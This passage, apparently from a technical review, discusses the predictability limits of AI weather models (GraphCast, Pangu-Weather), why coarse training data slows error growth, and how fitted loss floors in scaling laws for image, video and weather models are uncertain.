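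Some of the adjustments appear to correct real errors in ERA5. On average, the adjustments strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather-balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%. Most of the improvement came from changes specific to each starting state.

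Another possibility is that the procedure exploited quirks of the network, as adversarial attacks do when they change an image imperceptibly to make a classifier mislabel it. Vonich and Hakim reply that such attacks increase a model's error while their method reduces it. This argument is weak because an attacker who wants a particular wrong label also minimises the error measured against that label. Their stronger arguments are that the adjustments form large, physically sensible patterns and that a single starting state has to produce a good match at dozens of consecutive steps.

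### What hindsight can achieve

Even if GraphCast had no quirks, a fitted starting state would not show that the weather was predictable. Take a quantity x that doubles at every step and then receives a kick of +1 or −1, decided by a coin flip. The forecasting model includes the doubling but not the kicks. Suppose x starts at 0 and the first four kicks are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

| Step | True x | Forecast from the true start | Forecast from a fitted start |
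|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The fitted start is the sum of the first kick divided by 2, the second by 4, the third by 8 and the fourth by 16. The same method works for a sequence of kicks of any length, and the resulting forecast is never off by more than 1. The fitted start gives a better forecast than the true starting value because the model magnifies tiny changes to the start, which can then reproduce the effects of later kicks. Nobody could have found it at step 0, though, because it depends on coin flips that had not yet happened.

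Vonich and Hakim define the limit of predictability as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error. The coin-flip system has no such limit, but its irreducible loss, the squared error that remains when a predictor has only the inputs available at the start, grows about fourfold per step.

The atmosphere may behave similarly. A one-degree grid leaves out thunderstorms and other small disturbances. According to Zhang and colleagues, these keep adding error through β. They would affect GraphCast's forecasts much as the kicks do, and someone who knows the outcome could partly offset their effects in advance by adjusting the starting state. Finding a good starting state is therefore compatible with a strict two-week limit.

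Vonich and Hakim take the opposite view. They argue that if small-scale errors limited forecasts to two weeks, no starting state should give a skilful forecast beyond that. They think the simplest explanation is that small-scale errors have only a weak effect on large weather systems. They restrict this claim to large scales because their grid cannot represent small ones. The claim fits Durran and Gingrich's evidence that large-scale errors often matter more, but the coin-flip example shows that fitted starting states alone cannot establish it. A review by Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, describes the extended predictability as something that can arise "within AI models".

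### Using the method in real time

A forecaster working in real time could fit a starting state only to weather that has already happened. For example, they could adjust the state from two weeks ago until the forecast matches everything observed since, then run the model forward from today. Weather centres already do something similar over much shorter windows when they estimate the current state of the atmosphere.

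In the 14-day fits, errors grew after the fitted period at about the rate seen early in ordinary forecasts, and the advantage disappeared near day 30. Even the forecasts fitted to 32 days had about as much error on day 15 as an ordinary forecast has on day 5. A new forecast started from the weather on day 15 would therefore predict day 20 better than the fitted forecast would.

Finding such a state without hindsight would also require great precision. In a twin experiment with GraphCast, which lacks the rapid small-scale error growth of detailed physics models, errors doubled about once a day from day 3 onwards. At that rate, a small enough error would grow about 17 million times by day 27. To keep the error in the 500-hPa height below 50 metres on day 27, a forecaster would need to know the starting height to within about 3 micrometres in the directions where errors grow. If β is real, even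 this precision would be insufficient.

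## Why weather models trained on coarse data forecast so well

Learned weather models such as GraphCast forecast about as well as the best physics models, but tiny errors in the starting state grow much more slowly in the learned models. Selz and Craig (2023) found this slow growth in Pangu-Weather. They took five starting states for 26 June 2021 whose differences matched ECMWF's uncertainty about the atmosphere, and shrank those differences to a thousandth of their size. They then ran a three-day forecast from each state in both Pangu-Weather and ICON, a physics model from Germany's weather service, and measured how much the high-altitude winds varied across each model's five runs.

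In Pangu-Weather, the variance of the winds grew 3.1-fold in three days when the differences started tiny, close to the 2.3-fold growth from differences of the original size. In ICON, the tiny differences grew so fast in the first hours that the variance after three days was about 100,000 times that in Pangu-Weather. ICON therefore showed the real butterfly effect, in which smaller errors grow faster, and Pangu-Weather did not.

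In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) repeated the test with six learned models of very different designs. They ran some of the models on both graphics processors (GPUs), the usual hardware for neural networks, and ordinary processors (CPUs).

| Model | Design | Time step | Fast growth of tiny errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | Transformer | 6 or 24 hours | None |
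| Aurora | Larger transformer, pretrained on varied data | 6 hours | None |
| FourCastNet | Network that works on waves around the globe | 6 hours | Weak, and only on GPUs |
| NeuralGCM | Physics equations with a learned part for small scales | 1 hour | Only on GPUs |
| GraphCast | Graph network | 6 hours | Yes, but weaker on CPUs |
| GenCast | Diffusion model, which generates random samples | 12 hours | Weak (GPU only) |

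The fast growth came from numerical noise. GPUs often round numbers more coarsely, and the rounding errors were larger than the tiny differences being tested. In ICON, early errors grew where it was raining, especially in thunderstorms, but in the learned models they did not.

Selz and Craig also varied the starting error from its full size down to a thousandth and measured how long the runs took to drift apart by a set amount. In ICON, this time levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In the models without noise, each reduction in the starting error added about the same amount of time, which would imply that weather has no predictability limit. GraphCast levelled off at about 15 days on a GPU and 17 on a CPU, but only because of rounding noise.

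### Predicting the past

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace both the slow error growth and the accurate forecasts to coarse-grained training data, which lacks small scales, fast changes or whole variables. They studied the atmosphere as recorded in ERA5, a simplified global climate simulator called PlaSim, and a small set of equations called the two-scale Lorenz 96 system. For each system, they trained some networks to predict the next state and others, with the same design, to predict the previous one.

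The networks that predicted the past worked surprisingly well. On ERA5, the anomaly correlation for 500-hPa height stayed above 0.6 for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The gap was wider for PlaSim.

Running a physics model backwards fails almost at once. Friction and heat loss make different states more alike, so reversing time magnifies small differences. Reversing time also flips the signs of the Lyapunov exponents. In the 1963 Lorenz system, the exponent of −14.6 becomes 14.6, so errors grow 16 times faster than in a forecast. In the atmosphere, the smallest scales lose energy fastest, so they would be the first to grow out of control.

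A trained network avoids this because it estimates the most likely earlier state instead of running the equations in reverse. The system x′ = 0.9x + w, with random kicks of variance 0.19 and a long-run variance of 1, shows the difference. Dividing the current value by 0.9 ten times gives an estimate of x ten steps ago, but it also magnifies the kicks, so the error variance is 7.2. The best estimate multiplies the current value by 0.9 ten times instead, and its error variance is 0.88, the same as for a forecast ten steps ahead.

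Coarse weather data resemble this system because omitted variables act partly like random kicks, as Mori and Zwanzig's equations show. The resemblance is incomplete, since the past is still harder to predict than the future. In the tropics, forecasts of high-altitude winds in ERA5 stayed useful 1.9 times as long as predictions of the past, compared with about 1.4 times as long outside the tropics. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger heating and mixing in the tropics, which are hard to reverse and still leave traces in coarse data.

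### Twelve networks for one system

The Lorenz 96 experiment tests the role of coarse-graining most directly, because the complete data are available. The system has eight slow variables representing large-scale weather and 256 fast ones representing small-scale processes. One time unit corresponds to about five days of weather.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 networks of the same internal size to minimise squared error, six to predict the future and six to predict the past. In each group, three networks received only the slow variables and three received all the variables, with time steps of 1, 5 or 10 times the numerical solver's step. The table compares three of the forecasting networks with the true equations. Its growth rates are for tiny errors, measured in the slow variables.

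| Forecaster | Error growth rate (per time unit) | Error after one step |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 21.9 | – |
| All variables, shortest step | 26.8 | 0.038 |
| Slow variables only, shortest step | 3.05 | 0.0056 |
| Slow variables only, longest step | 2.81 | 0.048 |

The growth rates vary a lot between starting states, but the two kinds of network differ by far more. Tiny errors double in about four hours of weather time in the true system, but take more than a day to double in the network with only slow variables and the longest step. Training on complete data restored the fast growth and made predictions of the past blow up, as they do in the equations. It also made forecasts worse, with an error in the slow variables at 4.5 days about seven times that of the network trained on the coarsest data.

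Fast error growth may not explain all of that sevenfold difference. After one step of the shortest length, before errors had much time to grow, the complete-data network's error was 6.8 times that of the slow-variable network. The complete-data network had to predict 264 numbers instead of 8, and the slow variables made up only about 3% of its training loss. A network that received all 264 variables but was scored only on the slow ones would help separate poor fitting from error growth, but none of the twelve networks had this design.

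### Averaging over the small scales

Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that a network trained on coarse data learns how small scales affect large ones on average, without carrying along the errors in the small scales themselves. A toy system shows how this can help:

next x = 0.9x + 0.1y

Here x is a large-scale quantity and y is a small-scale one that is always +1 or −1. The first binary digit of a hidden number θ determines y. At each step, θ doubles and drops its integer part, as in the logistic-map calculation. A forecaster who knows x exactly and θ to ten binary digits can therefore predict y for ten steps. After that, the simulated values of y are unrelated to the real ones.

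| Steps ahead | Squared error if y is simulated throughout | Squared error if y is replaced by its average, 0 | Squared error with the known y, then 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.034 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.046 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.052 | 0.046 |
| 30 | 0.104 | 0.053 | 0.052 |

Simulating y gives perfect forecasts for ten steps. By step 20 it does worse than ignoring y, because the forecast misses the real kicks either way and simulating y adds wrong ones. The atmosphere's large scales are also chaotic, so they would amplify the wrong kicks.

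Physics models also have to approximate processes smaller than their grid cells, usually with simplified formulas written by scientists. A finer grid makes them less dependent on these formulas but adds small-scale motions in which errors grow quickly. A learned model fits the average effect of the small processes directly to data.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues use the slower growth of errors in coarse data mainly to explain why learned forecasting works at all. Forecasting by finding close matches in past weather would require about 10³⁰ years of records, according to a 1994 estimate, but current models train on about 40 years. Slower error growth should reduce the amount of data needed. The paper also gives other reasons, including that networks learn a general rule instead of copying past cases and can apply what they learn from one region to another.

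### Shorter steps in Pangu-Weather

Pangu-Weather provides a test on real weather data because its developers trained four separate networks, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Normally, the 24-hour network covers most of the forecast period and the others fill in the times between. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network on its own. The useful forecast length fell from 9.3 days with 24-hour steps to 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. Tiny errors also grew much faster with 1-hour steps, at a rate closer to ICON's.

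They interpret both changes as effects of less coarse-graining in time. A simpler explanation for the shorter forecasts is that each step adds some model error, and the 1-hour network takes 24 steps to cover a day. If the errors do not grow, the 1-hour network can match the 24-hour network only if its error per step is about a fifth as large when the errors are independent, or 1/24 as large when they all point in the same direction.

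*Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) found a similar pattern with a small network trained on ERA5. Predicting a distant time in one large step gave much better forecasts than repeating a 1-hour step. This result fits either explanation, since a large step avoids accumulated error and removes fast changes from the training pairs.

Two runs of the same network from almost the same state should have almost the same errors, which should largely cancel when the runs are compared. Accumulated error alone therefore does not explain why tiny differences grow faster. The differences would grow quickly only if the network itself amplified them.

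The 1-hour network amplifies small differences, but some of that growth looks unphysical. The network produced more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains and behaved unrealistically near the poles, and its fastest early growth did not consistently occur where it was raining. Short steps do not always cause fast growth. In Lorenz 96, a tenfold shorter step barely changed the growth rate when the fast variables were missing, and NeuralGCM, when run on a CPU, takes hourly steps without fast growth. However, NeuralGCM's training penalised errors in forecasts up to five days long, while Pangu-Weather was trained on only one step at a time.

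The Pangu-Weather result is therefore weaker evidence for the coarse-graining explanation than the Lorenz 96 result. Training a 1-hour network on forecasts several days long would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from accumulated error.

### Averaging losses and imperfect records

Another explanation for the missing butterfly effect is that squared-error training rewards smooth forecasts. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) explains that a storm forecast at the right strength but in the wrong place counts as two errors, one where the storm should be and one where it was forecast, so a weaker, blurred storm can score better. *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models* (2026) finds that an ideally trained deterministic model approximates the average of all possible outcomes over the lead times used in training. Small features that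 could appear in many places mostly cancel out in that average.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that minimising squared error is not the main cause of slow error growth, because their Lorenz 96 networks also minimised squared error, yet errors grew quickly in the networks trained on complete data. But with complete data, the present state determines the next one, so there is almost nothing to average over. When small scales are missing, the forecast that minimises squared error averages over their possible effects. Averaging and coarse-graining may therefore be two parts of the same mechanism.

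Their stronger evidence comes from diffusion models, which produce sharp forecasts but also lack the butterfly effect. A diffusion model uses random numbers to choose among possible outcomes, and both research teams kept those numbers the same in every run to isolate the effect of the starting error. This is a fair test of sensitivity to the starting state, but the evidence is limited because fixing the numbers turns off the model's main way of representing unpredictable small scales.

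Selz and Craig favour errors in the training data as the explanation for why small errors grow so slowly in these models. They estimate that each state in a reconstruction such as ERA5 differs from the real atmosphere by about a thousand times the errors in their test. No network could learn from such records how errors that small grow. Hassanzadeh and colleagues show that the slow growth can occur without errors in the training data, because it also appeared in networks trained on exact data from PlaSim and the slow Lorenz 96 variables. Errors in ERA5 could still contribute to it in models of the real atmosphere.

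### What coarse-graining does to the floor

Extra inputs never raise the irreducible loss, so a predictor given all 264 Lorenz 96 variables could do at least as well as the network given only the slow ones. For the shortest step, the slow-only network's squared error in the slow variables is about 98% lower than the complete-data network's, so at least that share of the complete-data network's error is reducible. Using coarse data probably raised the irreducible loss slightly but lowered the reducible error by much more.

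Removing small scales from the target lowers the irreducible loss, because a model scored on a smoothed map no longer has to predict where each thunderstorm will be. The loss can fall in this way without any change in how predictable the atmosphere is.

Slow error growth inside a network doesn't show that the atmosphere's predictability limit has moved, either. In the toy system, two runs that replace y with its average get closer at every step, so a twin experiment would make x look predictable forever. But their squared error against the real x still rises to 0.053, even if the starting x is known exactly. The same problem affects the starting states that Vonich and Hakim fitted with GraphCast.

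### Ensembles with too little spread

Slow error growth can make an ensemble overconfident. Even when the starting differences were realistic in size, ICON's wind variance after three days was 1.9 times Pangu-Weather's. If ICON's spread is right and the winds follow a bell curve, a forecast with Pangu-Weather's spread has a log loss 0.19 bits per wind value higher than it would with ICON's, even if its average is perfect.

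GenCast creates its ensembles by random sampling, but *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) found that differences between GenCast's forecasts grew too weakly at planetary scales compared with those in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts, because today's starting errors are large enough to outweigh it. They suggest it could matter more in rare situations, such as widespread thunderstorms over North America, when small-scale errors may spread unusually quickly. As a remedy, they discuss training a model on physics-based ensembles whose members start with tiny differences. Such a model would probably work only for starting errors of the size used in its training, so they expect it to have little practical use.

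## Loss floors fitted to images, video and weather data

A twin experiment measures how predictable a model of the atmosphere is. Scaling studies instead look for a limit in recorded data by fitting a loss floor, L∞, to the losses of a series of models.

### Reading a floor off a curve

Suppose three models, each ten times the size of the one before, have losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25. The first tenfold increase in size removed 0.50 and the next removed 0.25. Under the usual formula, L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α, every tenfold increase removes the same share of the loss above the floor, L∞. Here that share is one half, so further increases would remove 0.125, 0.0625 and so on. These add up to 0.25, so the floor is 2.00.

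An error of 0.02 in the middle loss, less than 1%, moves the floor by three to five times as much:

| Middle loss | Improvements | Fitted floor | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.48 | 0.52, then 0.23 | 2.07 | 0.35 |
| 2.50 | 0.50, then 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| 2.52 | 0.48, then 0.27 | 1.90 | 0.25 |

A higher floor comes with a steeper exponent, since a curve that bends sharply has less far left to fall.

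More models help only if their sizes cover a wide range. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, trained video models on footage from car cameras and published the losses for eleven model sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters. The next table shows fits of the formula to those losses with the exponent fixed at different values. The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between the curve and the measured losses.

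| Exponent α | Floor, all 11 models | Typical error | Floor, 6 largest models | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value with no floor | 0 | 2.2% | 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.15 | 0.039 | 1.4% | 0.047 | 0.3% |
| 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.8% | 0.060 | 0.4% |
| 0.28 | 0.071 | 1.5% | 0.068 | 0.6% |

An exponent of 0.21 fits best across all eleven models, which span a 700-fold range of sizes, and Besnier and colleagues report almost exactly that fit. Across the six largest models, which span an 18-fold range, a curve with no floor fits as well as any other. The five image-compression models that Li and colleagues fitted without a constant span an even narrower 15-fold range.

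The slope of the curve explains the trade-off. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, the slope at loss L is

−α(1 − L∞/L).

The average loss for the six largest driving models is 0.091. At that loss, an exponent α of 0.21 with a floor L∞ of 0.060 gives about the same log-log slope, −0.07, as an exponent of 0.07 with no floor. A short curve is enough to estimate the slope well, but separating α from L∞ requires measuring how the slope changes.

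Leaving out the constant can therefore distort the exponent badly. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted six language models from the Pythia series with and without the constant, and the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) warns that almost equally good fits can extrapolate very differently, and proposes replacing the usual local search for the best fit with an optimiser whose result comes with a guarantee. This would make fits reproducible, but other curves would still fit nearly as well.

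All of this assumes that the power law is exact. If the shape of the curve is also uncertain, the floor is even less certain. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) argues that the irreducible term and the parameter for the curve's shape amount to one degree of freedom, and that a fitted floor "is therefore not a measurement of the irreducible error". The best loss any model has reached on fresh data gives firmer information, because the irreducible loss cannot be higher than that. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses such a value as the upper end of the range it considers for text.

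### Floors for small photographs

Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI began the practice of interpreting L∞ as the entropy of images and video. They used the same basic design for every kind of data, a transformer that predicts each token in a sequence from the ones before it. For small photographs, the tokens are the colour values. An encoder first compresses larger photographs and video frames into a shorter list of codes. Henighan and colleagues fitted the loss separately against model size and training compute.

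| Data | Tokens per example | Floor from model size (nats per token) | Floor from compute (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 8×8 pixels | 192 | 3.12 | 3.13 |
| Photographs, 16×16 pixels | 768 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Photographs, 32×32 pixels | 3,072 | 2.20 | 2.21 |
| Photographs, 64×64 pixels, as 256 codes | 256 | 3.99 | 4.09 |
| Photographs, 64×64 pixels, as 1,024 codes | 1,024 | 3.07 | 3.17 |
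| Video, 16 frames of 256 codes | 4,096 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

Higher-resolution photographs have a lower loss floor per token but a higher one per picture. At 8×8 pixels, the floor is 3.12 nats per token, or 599 nats for a whole picture of 192 tokens.

Henighan and colleagues concluded that billion-parameter models might be nearly perfect models of the 8×8 photographs. Their fit against model size puts such a model about 4 nats per picture above the floor, which is under 1% of the total loss, so the conclusion is reasonable. But the floor is uncertain by almost as much, since the fit against compute gives 602 nats and a fit against the amount of training data gives 599. The reducible loss could easily be half or twice this 4-nat estimate.

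The models are much further from the floor at 32×32 pixels, where the same formula puts a billion-parameter model about 360 nats per picture above it. Getting within 1 nat would take about 2 × 10⁴⁶ operations, or about 10²⁰ times the compute of the largest training runs today.

The trends cannot all continue that far. Henighan and colleagues noticed that their compute trend, if extended, eventually predicts a lower loss than a fully trained model could reach with the amount of data such a run would use. At least one trend must break before they cross. They suggest that the compute curve bends there and follows the data curve. This bend need not change the floor, but it means that the curve used to estimate the floor changes shape somewhere beyond the last measurement.

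They also fitted curves in a case where the irreducible loss is known to be zero. The models answered generated mathematics problems, each with a single correct answer that follows from the question. On problems harder than those in training, the fitted floor was 0.28 nats per token when fitted against model size and 0.14 when fitted against compute. The mismatch between training and test problems probably explains much of this, since more practice on easy problems may never teach a model to solve the hard ones. In that case, the fitted constant includes error that a different training set could remove. This error cannot be identified from the shape of the curve, and the irreducible loss for photographs is not known, so a fitted floor cannot be checked against it.

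### Video codes and video latents

The video floor of about 1.0 nat per token applies to encoded frames, not to raw pixels. Henighan and colleagues' encoder replaced each 64×64 frame with 256 codes, each from a list of 4,096. A code carries at most 12 bits, so an encoded frame carries at most 3,072 bits, compared with 98,304 for the raw frame. The model doesn't have to predict what the encoder discards, including much of the sensor noise, which can take up half the bits of a greyscale photograph.

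The choice of encoder can change the floor about threefold. The same 64×64 photographs have a floor of about 1,050 nats per picture when encoded as 256 codes and about 3,250 nats when encoded as 1,024 codes. Earlier frames also lower the floor. With the same encoder, the floor is about 4 nats per code for still photographs and about 1 nat per code for video, where the model can usually copy most of the scene from the previous frame. This second comparison is rough because the photographs and videos come from different collections.

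More recent studies have continued to use encoded video. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) used 8.6 years of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four video game. The paper's world model predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and one player's controller inputs. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.49 when the encoder produced 256 codes per frame, and to the power 0.62 when it produced 540. Henighan and colleagues had found about 0.7 for every kind of data they tried, but Pearce and colleagues used a later and more reliable method.

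The *Bleeding Edge* data should have a positive loss floor, because the model does not receive the other seven players' inputs. But the fits cannot confirm this, since Pearce and colleagues restricted the constant to values of at least 0.1 and so would have found a positive floor for any data.

The driving models use a different loss altogether. Besnier and colleagues' encoder reduces a 2.5-second clip from about 10 million colour values to about 233,000 numbers, called latents. The model sees the first frame and a mixture of the clip's latents with random noise,

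mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × clip,

and has to predict the difference between clip and noise. Rearranging gives

clip − noise = (clip − mixture)/(1 − t).

The model receives the mixture and t as inputs, so only the clip is uncertain. The irreducible squared error is the variance of the clip given the mixture and the first frame, divided by (1 − t)². This error depends on the traffic and on how often training uses each value of t, and it isn't an entropy. A floor from this study therefore cannot be compared with one from Henighan and colleagues or from Pearce and colleagues.

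Even within the study, the floor depends on what grows along the curve:

| What grows | What stays fixed | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|
| Training length | 1.6 million parameters | 0.147 |
| Training length | 1.1 billion parameters | 0.078 |
| Model size | 10 million training clips | 0.0595 |
| Compute, with the best mix of size and training length | – | 0.0522 |

The value of 0.147 is the limit of a small network, not an irreducible loss, because larger models do much better. The fit against model size still includes the extra loss from stopping after 10 million clips. Model size and training length both increase only in the compute fit, so 0.0522 is the best candidate for the irreducible loss, though Besnier and colleagues advise caution even with that value because the footage is finite.

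They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model to test the compute curve, which predicted a loss of 0.0753. The model reached 0.0781, an error of 3.6%. Above the fitted floor of 0.0522, the predicted loss was 0.0231 and the actual loss was 0.0259, which is 12% higher. Besnier and colleagues think the gap probably came from the lower learning rate they needed to keep the large model stable. A floor higher than 0.0522 would have the same effect, and one run is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

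### Learning that continues near the floor

Henighan and colleagues tested whether a flat loss curve means that a model has little left to learn, using ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They took transformers that had learned to predict 32×32-pixel photographs, replaced the output layer with a classifier, and trained the whole network to name the object in each picture. For comparison, they trained identical networks to name the objects without first learning to predict photographs.

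The networks trained on labels alone began to overfit as they grew. The error rate of the pretrained networks kept falling as a power law, even past 10 million parameters, where the loss curve for predicting pixels had visibly begun to flatten. Henighan and colleagues concluded that much of the important meaning lies in the "last few bits" near the irreducible loss.

According to Henighan and colleagues' formula, going from 10 million to 400 million parameters lowers the pixel loss by only about 3%, but that is some 250 nats per picture. Naming one of 1,000 categories takes at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A network can therefore learn a great deal about objects while its loss falls only slightly in percentage terms, because most of the loss comes from detail unrelated to them. The experiment doesn't show that the 250 nats were mainly about objects. Pretraining may also have helped in other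 ways, for example by protecting the larger networks from overfitting, as Henighan and colleagues point out.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, repeated the approach with a better method. Henighan and colleagues had taken the loss of a short training run from the middle of a longer one, which overstates the value of larger models. Yan and colleagues instead compared models of different sizes at the same total compute, in 35 runs for each of three resolutions. From these runs they predicted that a simple classifier, using the frozen features of a model trained with five times the compute, would classify 46.39% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and the measured accuracy was 46.41%.

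The driving models are a less formal example. The 9-billion-parameter model's loss was about 6% lower than the 1.1-billion-parameter model's. In a difficult five-second scene that Besnier and colleagues show, the smaller model's video breaks down after about 2.5 seconds, while the larger model's stays coherent to the end.

### Predicting pixels or abstract features

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has long argued that models should not predict pixels. His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder network turns a video into abstract features, and a second network predicts the features of hidden parts from those of the visible parts, so the model never has to generate the missing pixels. As *Probing the Latent World* (2026) summarises the case, this lets the encoder capture regularities such as how objects move without "being distracted by stochastic, uninformative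 surface details".

For example, no model can predict exactly where each leaf on a tree in the wind will be, and for most purposes nobody needs to know. Features that record only "a tree in the wind" represent all those arrangements of leaves identically, which lowers the irreducible loss just as shrinking a photograph does.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the largest published test of the idea. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then correctly identified the action in 77.3% of clips on a test that depends on motion. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan movements for real robot arms without training on the specific tasks.

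However, random detail such as the leaves stops affecting what a model trained on log loss learns once the model assigns it the right probabilities. It then only adds a constant to the loss. Predictable detail is a bigger problem, because log loss counts a nat saved on the grain of a road surface the same as a nat saved on whether a pedestrian will step into the road, and a video contains far more road surface. Learning either one lowers a pixel model's loss, but the model may use most of its capacity and training on the surface.

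The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much compute is needed. Yan and colleagues extrapolate that next-pixel prediction could exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet with about 10²⁴ operations, which is 2,000 to 5,000 times the 2–5 × 10²⁰ that two established methods, DINO and MAE, use to get comparable results. MAE also learns by predicting missing pixels, but it predicts whole patches at once, so much of the extra compute must come from predicting pixels one at a time. The extrapolation also goes several thousand times beyond the largest run that Yan and colleagues trained.

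*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares the two approaches for video more directly, testing two versions of V-JEPA 2 alongside a pixel-reconstruction model and a model with a mixed objective. The V-JEPA models coped much better with corrupted images, were better at telling whether a video was running forwards or backwards, and still picked up fine visual cues. The four public models were trained separately and differ in more than their objective, so the objective may not account for the whole advantage. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites another study in which prediction, not reconstruction, made a video model's features useful for choosing actions. It also notes a drawback of the JEPA approach, that people and ordinary software cannot read the output.

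Predicting features makes it harder to know how much a model has left to learn. An encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving every video the same features. JEPA training includes measures to prevent this, but the loss still depends on which information the encoder keeps. *VJEPA* (2026) points out that V-JEPA's loss also does not estimate an entropy, because the model predicts a single set of features by regression, without assigning probabilities to alternatives.

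A low loss also does not guarantee that the encoder kept the information a task needs. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that better prediction of features does not prove that they preserve the distinctions needed for planning. If a small crack in a road decides whether a robot can cross it, an encoder that treats cracks as surface detail discards information the robot needs, while the pixels still contain it. This is the main argument for predicting pixels, and it agrees with what Henighan and colleagues found about the last bits. The V-JEPA 2 results show that the features kept enough information for recognising actions and moving robot arms.

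### Weather models without a fitted floor

Chaos and missing small scales guarantee that weather prediction has an irreducible loss above zero. Yu, Huang and colleagues nevertheless fitted curves with no constant term for this loss in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026). They trained versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora, AIFS and SFNO to predict ERA5 six hours ahead. The loss fell as a power of the amount of training data, with exponents from 0.34 for SFNO to 0.51 for Aurora. At Aurora's exponent, ten times the data cuts the loss by a factor of 3.2.

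Taken literally, these curves approach a loss of zero. More likely, the models were still far above the floor. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) notes that a straight line on logarithmic axes is a good approximation in that range. By the slope formula, a floor at a tenth of the current loss would reduce the apparent exponent by only a tenth, for example from 0.51 to 0.46. The exponents of the five models mostly differ by more than that, so the fits can't rule out such a floor.

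A low floor at six hours would not be surprising, because six hours is a small fraction of the forecast horizon. Yu and colleagues found that GraphCast and SFNO perform well with only one processing layer, and infer that a nearly linear rule captures most of the change over six hours.

Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, used much more compute and did see the loss level off. They trained transformers with up to 457 million parameters on hourly ERA5 data from 1979 to 2016, also to predict six hours ahead. Up to 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, the loss fell along a regular trend. They then extended the trend and trained two larger models to check it:

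| Parameters | Operations | Passes through the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 385 million | 3 × 10²⁰ | about 6 | Levelled off above the predicted loss |
| 1.24 billion | 2.25 × 10²¹ | about 14 | Levelled off above the predicted loss |

An irreducible loss would produce this pattern, but so would running out of data. Subramanian and colleagues think overfitting is the most likely cause, because the models did better on the years they had trained on than on a year they had not seen. A model limited only by the atmosphere's unpredictability would do equally badly on both. When they discouraged memorisation more strongly, the gap between the training and test years narrowed in the larger model, but its loss on the unseen year did not fall to the predicted level. They take this as further evidence of a data shortage. But the loss would also have stayed above the predicted level if the trend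 had been too optimistic, so the experiment does not rule out a contribution from a floor.

The driving models tolerated far more repetition. Besnier and colleagues cut the training footage for a 135-million-parameter model from 5,500 hours to 55, so the model saw each clip almost 200 times, but its loss rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. They suggest that repetition does less harm in their method because every pass mixes the clip with new noise, whereas an ordinary weather model gets the same input and target each time. The weather models that levelled off were also three to nine times larger, which makes memorisation easier. Training a large weather model with added noise on the same 38 years of ERA5 would help show whether the limit came from the method or the data.

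### Forecasts beyond six hours

A floor due to chaos should be easier to see at longer lead times, when small errors have had time to grow. In *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026) ran each model in the same family of transformers forward for up to 240 hours, feeding each six-hour prediction back in as the next input. They fitted a power law with no constant term to the error at each lead time.

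At a lead time of six hours, the power law fitted the combined error of all variables almost perfectly. The fit worsened until around 190 to 200 hours, then improved. The exponent moved steadily towards zero as the lead time grew, so extra compute reduced the error of a ten-day forecast by a much smaller proportion than that of a six-hour forecast.

The combined error also hid large differences among the 71 variables, so a single loss floor for the weather would average over quantities that behave differently. The error for low-level north–south winds stopped following the trend with training data at lead times beyond about 180 hours. The fits against compute also broke down at long lead times for some upper-level humidity, temperature and pressure-height variables, while others still followed a power law.

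The slope formula predicts this shrinking exponent if the floor makes up a growing share of the error. Suppose the true exponent is 0.2 at every lead time. If the floor is 5% of the error at six hours and 80% at ten days, the apparent exponent falls from 0.19 to 0.04.

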